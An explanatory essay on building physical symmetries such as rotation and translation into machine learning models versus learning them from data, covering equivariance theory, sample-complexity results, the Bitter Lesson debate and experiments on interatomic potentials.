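# Built-in physical symmetry versus scale in machine learning, and what the debate means for natural abstractions

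## What does it mean to build a symmetry into a model?

Many machine learning models take positions in space as input, such as the coordinates of atoms in a molecule, the pixels of a photograph, or the points a laser scanner returns from a street. The physical laws behind such data do not depend on where an observer puts the origin or which way the axes point. Rotating an isolated molecule, for example, does not change its energy. An engineer can build this symmetry into a model's architecture, so that training cannot undo it, or leave it out and rely on the model to learn it from examples. Researchers disagree about which is better, and the growth of models and data sets has sharpened the disagreement.

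Both courses involve inductive bias, meaning anything other than the data that makes a learning system favour some solutions over others. A built-in symmetry is an unusually clear example because symmetries already have an exact mathematical description.

### Groups, orbits and equivariance

A symmetry group is a set of transformations that leave the laws of a problem unchanged. Combining two members must give another member, one member must do nothing, and each member must have an inverse that undoes it. The rotations of a flat picture by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a small group. All rotations in three dimensions form an infinite one, written SO(3). The orbit of an input is the set of everything the group can turn it into, so a picture's orbit under the four flat rotations contains at most four pictures.

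Jegelka and Tahmasebi (2025), in *Recent developments in geometric machine learning*, a conference tutorial, put the central definition in one line. A function f is equivariant if

f(gx) = g f(x)

for every input x and every transformation g in the group. Rotating the input and then computing gives the same answer as computing first and rotating the answer. If the output does not change at all, so that f(gx) = f(x), the function is invariant. An equivariant model is one whose architecture guarantees the first equation for every setting of its weights, before training as well as after.

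For example, suppose two atoms sit at (0, 0) and (3, 0), and the bond between them acts like a spring with a natural length of 1 and a stiffness of 1, in arbitrary units. The energy is half the square of the stretch, ½(3 − 1)² = 2. The spring pulls the atoms together, with a force of (2, 0) on the first and (−2, 0) on the second. Rotating the pair anticlockwise by 90 degrees sends any point (x, y) to (−y, x), so the second atom lands at (0, 3). The distance is still 3, so the energy must still be 2, which is why energy is called invariant. The forces must turn with the atoms, to (0, 2) and (0, −2), which is why they are called equivariant.

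A generic network need not respect either requirement. Suppose that in every training example the second atom lies directly to the right of the first. A network could then fit the data perfectly with the formula ½(Δx − 1)², where Δx is the difference between the two x-coordinates. For the turned pair, Δx is 0, and the formula gives an energy of 0.5 instead of 2, along with a force of (1, 0) on the second atom, at right angles to the bond. The correct formula, which uses the distance, fits the training data equally well, so only inductive bias can determine which of the two the network learns.

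Standard components can break rotational equivariance. Lippmann and Hamprecht (2026), in *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning*, give the example of ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU leaves the vector (1, 1) unchanged. If the vector is first rotated by half a turn to (−1, −1), equivariance requires the output to be (−1, −1) too, but ReLU returns (0, 0).

### Sharing weights over shifts and turns

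The most familiar built-in symmetry is translation in image networks. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the picture and records how strongly the filter responds at each position. Because the weights are the same everywhere, an ear that moves ten pixels to the right produces the same response ten pixels to the right. Cohen and Welling (2016) prove this in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*. The response at x to a picture f shifted by t is the sum over pixels y of f(y − t) ψ(y − x), where ψ is the filter. Replacing y with y + t turns the sum into the response to the unshifted picture at x − t. Real pictures have borders, so the result holds only up to edge effects.

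Jegelka and Tahmasebi derive the same layer in the opposite direction, starting with a dense layer and imposing the symmetry. A dense layer that maps n numbers to n numbers has n² weights. If it must commute with every shift, with numbers that fall off one end reappearing at the other, many of those weights must be equal and only n are free. For a signal of 1,000 numbers, this reduces a million weights to a thousand. Practical filters have even fewer because designers also assume that nearby pixels matter most, which is a separate inductive bias.

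Ordinary convolution doesn't build in rotation symmetry. Cohen and Welling show that filtering a rotated picture is the same as filtering the original with the filter rotated the opposite way, then rotating the result. They therefore apply each filter in four orientations, 90 degrees apart, which produces a stack of four response maps from a single set of weights. When the picture turns by 90 degrees, each map turns with it and moves one place along the stack. Later layers convolve over position and orientation together. Including mirror images increases the stack to eight maps, and memory and running time rise with the size of the group. Lippmann and Hamprecht point out that in three dimensions, apart from essentially planar cases, the only finite rotation groups are those of the Platonic solids. A grid of 3D rotations therefore can't be made arbitrarily fine and still form a group.

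### Features that know how to turn

Molecules can point in any direction, so people who model them mostly work with continuous rotations. The simplest method is to give the network only quantities that rotation cannot change, such as distances and angles. In the two-atom example, the network receives only the number 3, so both orientations give the same input. This restriction limits the network little. Jegelka and Tahmasebi cite a theorem that any function of a set of vectors that is invariant under rotations and reflections depends only on their inner products, and that an equivariant function is a sum of the input vectors, each multiplied by an invariant coefficient. The force on the second atom has this form, since it is −2/3 times the bond vector (3, 0).

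The difficulty arises inside the network. Most molecular models work in layers, with each atom gathering messages from its neighbours, and a message made up only of distances carries no direction. Tensor field networks therefore sort their internal features by how they change under rotation. A scalar stays the same, a vector rotates with the molecule, and larger objects with five, seven or more components follow their own rules. A linear layer may mix vectors with vectors but not with scalars. To combine different kinds of feature, the network uses a fixed product borrowed from the quantum theory of angular momentum. For two vectors, the nine pairwise products of components regroup into one scalar (essentially the dot product), one vector (the cross product) and a five-component remainder. Functions like ReLU act only on scalars, which can then scale the vectors. These operations preserve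 the symmetry exactly for every angle, but they require a lot of computation. According to Lippmann and Hamprecht, the computation needed for a naive implementation of the products grows as the sixth power of the highest order of feature in the network; a later reformulation reduced this to the third power.

### Averaging and standard poses

One can also leave an ordinary network alone and put the symmetry around it. Group averaging runs the network f on every transformed version of the input and takes the mean,

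f̄(x) = (1/|G|) Σ f(g⁻¹x),

where |G| is the number of transformations in the group. For an output such as a force, one turns each prediction back before averaging. The faulty formula from the two-atom example shows what this buys. Over the four quarter turns Δx takes the values 3, 0, −3 and 0, the formula returns 2, 0.5, 8 and 0.5, and the mean is 2.75. Both orientations now have the same energy, as invariance requires, and it is the wrong energy. Symmetry secures consistency along an orbit. Accuracy still has to come from somewhere else.

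Canonicalisation replaces each input with one standard member of its orbit before passing it to the network. For lists whose order is irrelevant, sorting does this, so [5, 3, 4] and [4, 3, 5] both become [3, 4, 5]. For the two atoms, we rotate the pair until the second lies directly to the right of the first, apply the faulty formula, which happens to be correct there, and rotate the predicted forces back. This gives the right energy and forces at every angle, including 90 degrees, where the formula alone failed.

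Both methods have difficulties. Full averaging is impractical for a very large group, such as the reorderings of a big graph, as *A Canonicalization Perspective on Invariant and Equivariant Learning* (2024) notes. A rule that picks a single transformation cannot exist for inputs with a symmetry of their own. If the two atoms are identical, half a turn maps the pair onto itself, and no rule can determine which atom belongs on the right. *Frame Averaging for Invariant and Equivariant Network Design* (2021) instead averages over a small set of transformations computed from the input, but a small change in the input can still cause a sudden jump. Lippmann and Hamprecht describe an almost perfect sphere with a tiny dent that determines its standard pose. Smoothing out the dent and making another elsewhere barely changes the shape but rotates the whole pose.

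### Data augmentation

The alternative to all of these is data augmentation, which means training on transformed copies of the examples. Rotated copies of the two-atom data would show that the faulty formula is wrong, since it returns 0.5 where the label is 2, and training would push the network towards using the distance. Augmentation works with any architecture and any group, and even large systems such as AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's predictor of molecular structures, use it. But it does not guarantee the symmetry, because the network learns it only approximately and may lose it on inputs unlike those in training. Researchers measure how far a model departs from the symmetry by running it on an input and on a rotated copy, then rotating the first output to match. The difference between the two outputs is called the equivariance error. For the faulty formula and a quarter turn, the error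 in the energy is 1.5.

An engineer can both build in a symmetry and augment the training data. Networks using Cohen and Welling's group convolutions reached error rates of 6.46 per cent without augmentation and 4.19 per cent with it on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs.

### Passive and active symmetries

Whether it is safe to build in a symmetry depends on where the symmetry comes from. *Towards fully covariant machine learning* (Villar, Hogg and colleagues, 2023) applies physics' distinction between passive and active symmetries to machine learning. Passive symmetries come from free choices in describing the data, such as the origin and direction of the axes, the units, and the numbering of the atoms. These choices don't affect the world, so passive symmetries hold exactly and by definition. Active symmetries are observed regularities of nature, which an experiment could in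 principle refute. For example, a protein folds the same way whichever coordinates a chemist uses to describe it, which is a passive symmetry. It also folds the same way whichever way up it lies, which is an active symmetry because it rests on the observation that gravity is too weak to affect the folding.

Turning every vector by 30 degrees changes the numbers exactly as turning the axes by −30 degrees does, so the two kinds of symmetry look alike on paper. They differ when only part of the system is turned. If the two atoms have opposite charges and sit in an electric field along the x-axis, turning the atoms alone changes their energy, but turning the atoms and the field together does not. A rotation-invariant model that receives the positions but not the field must predict the same energy for both orientations of the atoms, so it will be wrong about at least one. The certainty of a passive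 symmetry therefore helps only when the model has all the relevant inputs. Villar and colleagues compare the search for missing inputs to the search for hidden confounders in causal inference. For example, if a protein folds differently after it is turned, some vector is missing from the data.

They add that exact active symmetries are rare outside the natural sciences. Rotating a handwritten 6 by 180 degrees makes it a 9, so a fully rotation-invariant digit classifier cannot distinguish the two.

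### The Bitter Lesson and Welling's reply

The best-known case against building in such knowledge is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton finds the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build in what they know about the domain and gain in the short run, but progress levels off and a general method that uses more computation overtakes them. Sutton argues that because computation keeps getting cheaper, researchers who assume it is fixed will overrate human knowledge. He lists symmetries among the things designers should stop building in, but he also credits modern vision networks with using "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances", and convolution is a built-in symmetry.

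A week later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that people had designed convolutional networks to handle translation, and that making a network learn to do so would multiply the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude. He gave no measurement to support this estimate.

Max Welling, who co-wrote the paper on group convolutions, replied the same spring with an argument from the trade-off between bias and variance, quoted in Clark (2019), *Import AI 143*. A flexible model trained on few examples fits the accidents of its sample (variance). Constraining the model reduces this problem but causes systematic errors wherever the constraint is false (bias). Welling argued that a model needs little human knowledge when it has enough data, but that otherwise "you will need to use human-knowledge to fill the gaps". His example of a problem that computation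 alone would not solve was self-driving cars. He still qualified the benefit in 2023. According to the abstract of his talk *Physics Priors in Machine Learning*, equivariance "sometimes dramatically reduces" the number of examples needed.

Sutton's argument depends on the price of computation and Welling's on the supply of data, so both can be right about different problems. But a true symmetry does not fit Welling's trade-off well, because an exactly correct constraint introduces no bias. There is therefore no statistical reason to drop it, however plentiful the data. The reasons to drop it are practical. Lippmann and Hamprecht report that equivariant layers often run slowly on hardware built for large matrix multiplications, and that several groups have found such models hard to train at scale.

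The debate continues in much the same terms. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026) restates it for interatomic potentials, which are models that predict the energy of a set of atoms and the forces on them. The paper cites the view that symmetries in physics are truths about the world rather than rules of thumb. On the other side, *Re-reading The Bitter Lesson* relays Vincent Sitzmann's forecast that learned representations will replace even explicit camera pose, the standard description in computer vision of a camera's position and orientation.

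### What "scale alone" already contains

Every side in this dispute trains models with some inductive bias. The transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, updates each element of its input with a weighted average over the others. The weights depend on the contents of the elements, and an average does not depend on the order of its terms. If the input is a set of atoms with no position numbers attached, reordering the atoms reorders the outputs and changes nothing else. As Lippmann and Hamprecht point out, this is exact permutation equivariance. It would be very hard to replace with augmentation, because twenty atoms have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings. (Language models add information about word order, because order matters in a sentence.) An "unconstrained" model is therefore one whose architecture does not enforce the symmetry in question, though it may enforce others.

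Training data also bring human knowledge into a model. In a 2025 interview, quoted by Rogers (2026) in a talk on the bitter lesson and language models, Sutton called language models "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge".

Whether a built-in symmetry keeps its value as models grow is a question about scaling laws. A scaling law is a power law fitted to measurements, such as L = A N^(−α), where L is the model's loss (its error on test data) and N is the number of training examples, parameters or computing operations. It is a straight line on logarithmic axes. The prefactor A sets the starting level of the loss, and the exponent α sets how fast it falls. With α = 0.5, a hundred times more data cuts the loss tenfold. If a symmetry halves A and leaves α at 0.5, a model without it needs four times as much data to reach the same loss, at any data size. If the symmetry instead raises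 α from 0.25 to 0.5, with A equal to 1 for both models, the model without it needs 10,000 examples to match the equivariant model's loss at 100, and a million to match its loss at 1,000. A comparison at a single data size can't distinguish the two kinds of gain, and a line fitted over a small range may bend outside it. The first evidence does not quite fit Welling's picture. Lippmann and Hamprecht cite experiments in which models with built-in equivariance improved faster as data grew, while augmented models were more accurate when data were scarce.

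## How much data should a correct symmetry save, according to theory?

As a rough estimate, building in a correct symmetry should reduce the number of examples a model needs by a factor of about |G|, the number of transformations in the symmetry group. If these transformations never change the label, one labelled example determines the label of every input they can turn it into. Symmetry under the four quarter turns would therefore reduce the number needed by a factor of four. This estimate can be far off for finite groups, and it is useless for continuous rotations, where |G| is infinite. Theorems published since 2020 give better estimates, though most of them concern models much simpler than a deep network.

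### What averaging removes

Early theory showed only that symmetry lowers certain upper bounds on a model's error. These bounds don't rule out ordinary training finding the symmetric solution anyway, in which case building in the symmetry would gain nothing. Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, proved that the gain is real and calculated its size in a simple case.

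The argument splits any function into a symmetric part, which averaging over the group leaves unchanged, and a remainder, which averages to zero. If every orientation of an input is equally likely, the product of the two parts averages to zero over the data, so their squared errors add. If the true function is symmetric, the remainder contributes only error, and averaging removes it, which lowers the expected squared error by exactly the remainder's mean square.

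For example, the faulty energy formula for two atoms returned 2, 0.5, 8 and 0.5 over the four quarter turns, while the true energy was always 2, so its mean squared error was 10.125. The averaged prediction of 2.75 has a squared error of 0.5625. The difference, 9.5625, is the variance of the four outputs. The same identity holds for any predictor, including a deep network, but only when all orientations are equally common. If every test pair lay along the x-axis, as the training pairs did, averaging would raise the error from 0 to 0.5625.

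The size of the remainder depends on the learner. Elesedy and Zaidi work it out for linear regression with d inputs drawn from a Gaussian distribution, n examples and label noise of variance σ². When n is greater than d + 1, the expected gain is

σ² · dim A / (n − d − 1),

where dim A is the number of independent directions in the space of weights that the symmetry rules out. Take 100 inputs, 201 examples and σ² = 1. Ordinary least squares then has an error of 1 beyond the unavoidable noise. If the order of the inputs doesn't affect the label, all 100 weights must be equal, which rules out 99 directions and cuts the error to 0.01. If the only symmetry is that flipping the sign of the first input changes nothing, that input's weight must be zero, and the error falls only to 0.99.

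The group of reorderings has 100! members, or about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷, but it reduces the error by a factor of only 100. In this model the gain depends on how many free parameters the symmetry removes. The symmetry lowers the prefactor of the scaling law but leaves the exponent unchanged, because the error shrinks as 1/(n − d − 1) with or without it.

### Kernels, and why group size can mislead

Kernel methods predict the label of a new input from its similarity to each training example. They are a useful intermediate case between linear regression and deep learning, because very wide networks behave like kernel methods under some training conditions. An invariant kernel measures the similarity between two orbits instead of between two individual inputs.

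With such a kernel, a learner behaves as if it had more examples than it has. Bietti, Venturi and Bruna (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability*, showed that the multiplier on the effective number of examples rises towards |G| as the sample grows, and that under their assumptions no method can do better in the limit. The saving can therefore be smaller than the full factor of |G| when data are scarce.

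*Learning with invariances in random features and kernel models* (Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2021) studies kernel methods and random features models, which are two-layer networks whose first layer stays at its random starting values. When inputs have many dimensions and the sample size grows as a power of the dimension d, invariance divides the number of examples needed by d^α, where α depends on the symmetry group. In random features models, it also divides the necessary width by the same factor. For shifts of a one-dimensional signal with d pixels, α is 1, so the saving is a factor of d, which is also the size of the group. If a smooth signal made of d frequencies can shift by any distance, the group is infinite but the saving is still a factor of d.

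An ordinary kernel needs about d³ examples to learn a cubic function, while a shift-invariant kernel needs about d². With d = 30, that is roughly 27,000 examples versus 900, ignoring constants. Simulations by Mei and colleagues with d = 30 agreed well with the predicted pattern.

They also found that averaging an ordinary kernel's predictions after training gains almost nothing. This is compatible with Elesedy and Zaidi's result, though the two seem to conflict. When examples are too few, kernel regression fits the simple part of the target and predicts roughly zero for the rest. The fitted function is already nearly symmetric, so averaging removes little, and it cannot supply the rest of the target. To help, the symmetry has to be present during fitting.

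Data augmentation meets this condition. In kernel ridge regression, which is standard kernel regression with a penalty on complicated functions, training on every transformed copy of every example produces exactly the same predictor as using an invariant kernel. Mei and colleagues take this equivalence from earlier work. Augmentation requires more computation, though, because the table of similarities grows from n rows to n|G|.

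### Continuous symmetries and the count of dimensions

Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023) give the most general result on kernels in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*. They assume that the inputs lie on a smooth space of finite extent and that the target function is invariant and has s derivatives, in a suitable average sense. They analyse the space of orbits instead of the original space. For points in a plane under rotation about the origin, each orbit is a circle identified by its radius, so the space of orbits has one dimension instead of two.

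The expected error, beyond unavoidable noise, falls in proportion to

(σ²V / n)^(s / (s + d/2)),

where V is the volume of the space of orbits and d is its dimension. A matching lower bound shows that no other method can achieve a better rate across all targets of this kind. A finite group divides V by |G| and leaves d alone, which has the same effect as multiplying the number of examples by |G|. For shifts of a 28 × 28 image, the multiplier is 784. A continuous group can also lower d, which raises the exponent.

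A molecule with m atoms has 3m coordinates. Three numbers describe a shift of the whole molecule and three more describe a rotation. None of the six affects the energy, so 3m − 6 dimensions remain. This reduces 9 dimensions to 3 for three atoms, which could be two bond lengths and the angle between the bonds, but only reduces 300 to 294 for a hundred atoms.

Suppose the energy of the three atoms has five derivatives (s = 5). The formula then gives an exponent of 5/9.5, or 0.53, without the symmetry and 5/6.5, or 0.77, with it. Cutting the error tenfold takes about 79 times as much data without the symmetry and 20 times as much with it. The theorem requires s to be more than half the dimension, so the energy of a hundred atoms must have at least 151 derivatives, which is a very strong assumption. With s = 151, the exponents are 0.502 and 0.507, and a tenfold cut takes 98 times as much data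 without the symmetry and 94 times as much with it. Building in rigid motion should therefore steepen the learning curve a great deal for small molecules but hardly at all for large ones.

Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, derive the same pattern for model size. In their analysis, the error falls as a power of the number of parameters, with an exponent inversely proportional to the dimension. For m atoms, removing rigid motion raises this exponent by a fraction 6/(3m − 6), which is 200 per cent for three atoms and 2 per cent for a hundred.

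This prediction for large systems concerns only the exponent. A continuous symmetry also changes the prefactor, so an equivariant model of a large molecule could keep a constant-factor advantage. Counting coordinates may also overstate the difficulty. Stiff bonds keep real molecules close to a smaller set of shapes, and a model that adds up contributions from each atom's surroundings has to learn about only one neighbourhood at a time. For an atom with 20 neighbours, rotation removes three of the 60 relative coordinates, or 5 per cent.

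Tahmasebi and Jegelka find a much larger gain from symmetry under reordering m identical atoms, which multiplies the effective sample size by m! (m factorial). But models on both sides of the debate usually get this gain, because a transformer without positional encodings already has permutation symmetry.

### When the symmetry is only roughly true

A handwritten digit keeps its meaning under a slight tilt but not under half a turn. Slight tilts do not form a group, because enough of them add up to half a turn. *Approximation-Generalization Trade-offs under (Approximate) Group Equivariance* (Petrache and Trivedi, 2023) extends the theory to such partial symmetries, which hold for only some of the transformations, and to approximate ones, where every transformation changes the function by at most a small amount.

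Welling's trade-off between bias and variance fits an exact symmetry poorly, but it applies when the data break the symmetry, because enforcing it then adds an error that more data cannot remove. Petrache and Trivedi bound the total error and give conditions under which the best choice is a model whose departure from symmetry matches that of the data. Because these are upper bounds, a model with a higher bound may still have a lower error on a particular problem.

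In the linear example, whether an approximate symmetry helps depends on the amount of data. Suppose the 100 true weights are only nearly equal, so that forcing them to be equal adds 0.01 to the squared error. With n examples, this constraint also removes an error of 99/(n − 101) due to noise. The symmetric model is therefore more accurate up to about 10,000 examples and less accurate after that. If the mismatch adds 0.1 instead, the crossover comes at about 1,100 examples.

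### How much augmentation is enough?

Applying every transformation in a large group to the data is impossible, so practitioners use a random selection. In *Data Augmentation*, Tahmasebi, Weber and Jegelka (2026) calculate how many transformations they need. Their theorem covers projection estimators, which fit a function as a weighted sum of r fixed building blocks. If only r_inv independent combinations of these blocks are invariant, about r/r_inv random transformations are enough to reach the same optimal rate as using the whole group.

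In the linear example, r is 100 and r_inv is 1. Up to a constant factor, 100 random reorderings would therefore work as well as all 9 × 10¹⁵⁷. A single random selection can work for every target function if it is larger by a logarithmic factor.

Tahmasebi and colleagues also prove that exact invariance requires the whole group, provided the building blocks are varied enough. So for these estimators, augmentation can match a built-in symmetry in data efficiency, and the built-in symmetry adds exactness. Averaging the predictions after fitting works equally well here, unlike in Mei and colleagues' kernel case. This is because a projection estimator estimates the complicated parts of the target with a lot of noise, which averaging can remove, rather than shrinking them towards zero.

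Augmentation can also do harm when the transformations are not true symmetries of the data. *The Geometry of Invariant Learning* (Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand, 2026) bounds the gap between training and test error by three quantities: how far the augmented data differ from the original data, how strongly the model depends on individual training examples, and how sensitive it is to the choice of transformations. All three depend on the largest change that a transformation can make to an input. Larger changes do more to reduce overfitting but make the training data less like the cases the model will meet. If the data are exactly symmetric, augmentation does not alter their distribution and the first quantity is zero, so this risk matters mainly for approximate symmetries and for data with preferred directions. The paper also cites earlier studies in which augmentation improved accuracy on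 some classes of image and reduced it on others.

### Which results reach trained networks?

Elesedy and Zaidi's averaging identity applies to trained deep networks, but it does not give the size of the asymmetric remainder after training. Their formula for that size covers only linear regression. The kernel theorems apply to networks only in the regime where networks behave like kernels, and the new augmentation theorem does not cover deep networks. Petrache and Trivedi's bounds can include networks, but only as worst-case guarantees over every function the architecture can represent.

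A wide enough fully connected network, in which every unit receives every input, can imitate any convolutional network, so any difference in how much data the two need must come from which solution training finds. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) proved such a difference for fully connected networks of any depth and width in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*

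The proof relies on a symmetry of the training process itself. Suppose we train a fully connected network from Gaussian random weights by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps. If we rotate the whole d-dimensional input space, for training and test data alike, the distribution of the network's predictions over random starting weights does not change. This rotation mixes pixel values with one another, which is different from turning the picture. Training therefore treats the individual pixel axes no differently from any other set of perpendicular axes in the input space.

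A small example shows why a learner with this rotation symmetry can need many training examples. Suppose each input has d entries, all zero except one, which is either 1 or −1, and the label is the sign of that entry. The learner can use only the inner products between a new input and the training inputs. If the new input's non-zero entry is in a position not seen in training, all of these products are zero whichever sign it has, so the learner can only guess. After d/2 examples, at least half the positions are still unseen, so the error rate is at least a quarter.

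In the main theorem, the input is d entries of Gaussian noise, and the label is whether the first half has a larger sum of squares than the second. A fully connected network needs on the order of d² examples to learn this, while a small convolutional network needs a number that does not grow with d. Li and colleagues prove a smaller gap, of order d, on a different task for Adam and AdaGrad, training methods that adjust the step size for each weight separately.

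This is strong evidence that architecture can reduce the data that trained networks need, but it comes from specially constructed tasks. It also does not isolate the effect of translation symmetry. Shifting an input by half its length swaps the two halves and reverses the label, so the target is not shift-invariant. The convolutional network benefits from sharing weights and from pooling its responses within blocks.

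### Measuring the saving on a known symmetry

*Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate* (Adly, 2026) tested the factor of |G| on small trained networks. The inputs are points in a flat ring. Each point's label depends only on its angle and alternates between n "petals" and the gaps between them, so turning a point by 1/n of a circle never changes its label. Adly varied n from 1 to 12 and recorded the smallest training set with which at least three of five runs reached 80 per cent accuracy.

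All five kinds of model used the same 1,185-parameter network. The equivariant model averaged its output over n correctly rotated copies of the input. A "wrong-group" control averaged over the same number of copies but rotated them in steps 0.7 times the correct size. A third model had no constraint, and a fourth added a penalty on large weights. The fifth, the augmented model, was trained on the rotated copies but made each prediction from a single input. The table gives the number of examples that four of them needed.

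| Petals (n) | Equivariant | No constraint | Weight penalty | Wrong group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 800 |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| 6 | 100 | 800 | 800 | 3,200 |
| 8 | 200 | 1,600 | not reached | 6,400 |
| 12 | 400 | 6,400 | not reached | not reached |

With 12 petals, the unconstrained model needed 16 times as much data as the equivariant one, close to the predicted factor of 12. Adly summarised the trend with an exchange rate, which is 1 if doubling the number of petals doubles the equivariant model's relative saving. The estimate was 1.28, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.92 to 2.05.

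That interval ignores the variation between training runs. A wider interval that includes it, from a smaller replication, runs from −0.63 to 1.72 and contains zero. The average rate in that replication was only 0.54, and the saving at 12 petals was a factor of two. A further run with more closely spaced training sizes gave a rate of −0.82, with an interval too wide to determine even the sign. Adly also chose this measure after seeing the first results, because every model needed more data as the number of petals increased. The experiment therefore supports a saving of roughly the predicted kind on this task, but it does not establish the rate. Any saving was in data rather than computation, since the equivariant model runs the network n times for each example.

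The wrong-group control shows that averaging over copies does not help by itself. With three petals, the correct step is 120 degrees and the control's step is 84 degrees, so a point at the centre of a petal gets averaged with two points in the gaps. The equivariant model's advantage over this control grew with n, and the interval for that trend excludes zero. The control needed more data than the unconstrained model at every n from 3 upwards, though the interval for the trend in that difference includes zero.

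In the main experiment, the augmented model never reached the target with three or more petals. In the replication, Adly averaged its predictions over the orbit at test time, and its accuracy curves were then identical to the equivariant model's throughout training. This follows from the design, because the augmented model's training loss used the average output over all n copies, so both models were trained the same way. Adly notes that the equivalence would not hold for networks like Cohen and Welling's, which keep the symmetry in their internal layers. The failure without averaging is also only weak evidence against ordinary augmentation, which penalises the error on each copy separately and so trains the model to get each one right.

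## Can a generic model learn a symmetry from data?

A generic model can learn a symmetry from transformed copies of its training examples, provided it does not need too many. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many copies each symmetry would require. It assumes that the energy changes substantially only when atoms move by about 0.1 ångström (Å), a hundred-billionth of a metre.

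For rotation, they considered an atom 4 Å from the centre of its neighbourhood, which is about the furthest distance that matters much within one layer of a network. Rotation can move the atom anywhere on a sphere with an area of 4π × 4², or about 201 Å². Dividing this sphere into patches of 0.1 by 0.1 Å gives about 20,000 positions, so about 20,000 rotated copies would cover it. Inversion, which sends every atom to the opposite side of the centre, needs only the original and one copy.

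| Symmetry | Copies needed | Current practice |
|---|---|---|
| Inversion | 2 | built in or learned |
| Rotation | about 20,000 | built in or learned |
| Translation in a repeating 10 Å cell | about 1,000,000 | built in |
| Translation in open space | infinite | built in |
| Reordering 30 neighbours | 30!, or about 2.7 × 10³² | built in |

These figures are rough. The rotation estimate counts the directions in which one atom can lie but omits the remaining turn about that direction, which would multiply the total by about 250. But large data sets already contain similar groups of atoms at different angles, and networks interpolate between examples. Tahmasebi, Weber and Jegelka's theorem on random augmentation also suggests that a small sample of transformations can stand in for a huge symmetry group.

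The number of copies therefore explains only part of current practice. The rest depends on how much extra work it takes to build each symmetry in. Permutation symmetry takes almost none, because a network only has to add up the contributions of an atom's neighbours without numbering them. Translation symmetry takes little more, since a network can describe each neighbour by its position relative to the central atom. Rotation symmetry requires the special products that tensor field networks use. *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance* (Shen, Nowara and colleagues, 2025) reports that rotation-equivariant networks can run 10 to 100 times slower than unconstrained ones, partly because programmers have optimised their code less. Whether the extra speed justifies leaving rotation out depends on how much accuracy a model loses by learning it imperfectly.

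### Measuring a learned symmetry

Comparing a model's outputs for an input and one rotated copy gives a crude measure of equivariance error. Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026) use a fuller measure in *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*. They run the model on a grid of orientations, rotate each output back to the original pose and take the standard deviation of the results. The faulty energy formula from the two-atom example returned 2, 0.5, 8 and 0.5 over the four quarter turns, so its equivariance error by this measure is 3.1.

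Shen and colleagues express equivariance error as a share of the loss. They use the same identity as Elesedy and Zaidi and count the variance over orientations as the part due to imperfect symmetry. For the faulty formula, that part is 94 per cent of the squared error. Neither measure alone shows how accurate a model is, because a model that always predicts zero has no equivariance error.

The same four outputs can also illustrate how to split a quantity by the way it transforms. They are the sum of three patterns:

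- a constant 2.75, which makes up 44 per cent of the mean square;
- −3, 0, 3, 0, which changes sign after half a turn and makes up 26 per cent;
- 2.25, −2.25, 2.25, −2.25, which changes sign after a quarter turn and makes up 30 per cent.

A correct energy would contain only the constant. Domina and colleagues make the corresponding split for rotations in three dimensions, where the parts are scalars, vectors and larger objects with five, seven or more components. They also separate the parts by how they behave under inversion. They can split the features inside a network as well as its output, and so see which kinds of feature each layer contains and when each kind appears in training.

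Researchers may want to test whether a hidden layer is equivariant without knowing how its features should transform. In *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026) do this by comparing how similar the features of different inputs are before and after a transformation. If two pictures produce similar features when upright, they should also produce similar features when both are rotated. A score below 1 rules out exact equivariance if the features transform in a way that preserves lengths and angles, but a score of 1 does not prove equivariance. In their experiments across several architectures and tasks, augmentation usually raised the score.

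### How fast training finds rotation symmetry

Domina and colleagues studied the Point-Edge Transformer (PET), an interatomic potential whose attention layers work on the links between each atom and its neighbours. PET has no built-in rotation symmetry and trains on randomly rotated structures. It can compute forces by differentiating its predicted energy, and these forces rotate correctly whenever the energy is invariant. The researchers also tested the harder option of having the network predict forces directly as a separate output.

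After 2,000 training passes through a varied set of molecules and materials, the median ratio of equivariance error to total error was 10 per cent for energy, 31 per cent for directly predicted forces and 26 per cent for directly predicted stress. Because squared errors add, the 31 per cent for forces accounts for only about 10 per cent of the squared error, so removing it completely would reduce a typical force error by about 5 per cent.

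The model acquired the symmetry unevenly. For about the first 20 passes, its outputs were almost entirely scalar, even for forces, which should be vectors. The vector part of the forces then became dominant quite suddenly. The five-component part of the stress appeared only after about 200 passes.

Shen and colleagues tracked the share of the loss on unseen data that came from imperfect symmetry in three other unconstrained models. It fell sharply in all three within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps, which can take only minutes.

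| Model | Task | Share after the early fall | Share later in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| EScAIP | forces on the atoms of small molecules | about 0.1% | 0.1–0.3% |
| Proteína | generating protein backbones from noise | 2% or less | 0.04–6%, depending on the noise level |
| VoxMol | removing noise from 3D grids of atomic density | about 2% | 5–10% |

The speed hardly depended on the size of the model or the training set. With only about 200 proteins, Proteína reached its low point after around 53 passes through the data, so it had trained on each protein in about 50 orientations, far fewer than 20,000.

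Shen and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the loss. Gradient descent is slow when the loss curves steeply in some directions and very gently in others. The ratio between the steepest and gentlest curvature was 10 to 1,000 times smaller for the symmetry part of the loss than for the rest, which makes the symmetry part much easier to minimise.

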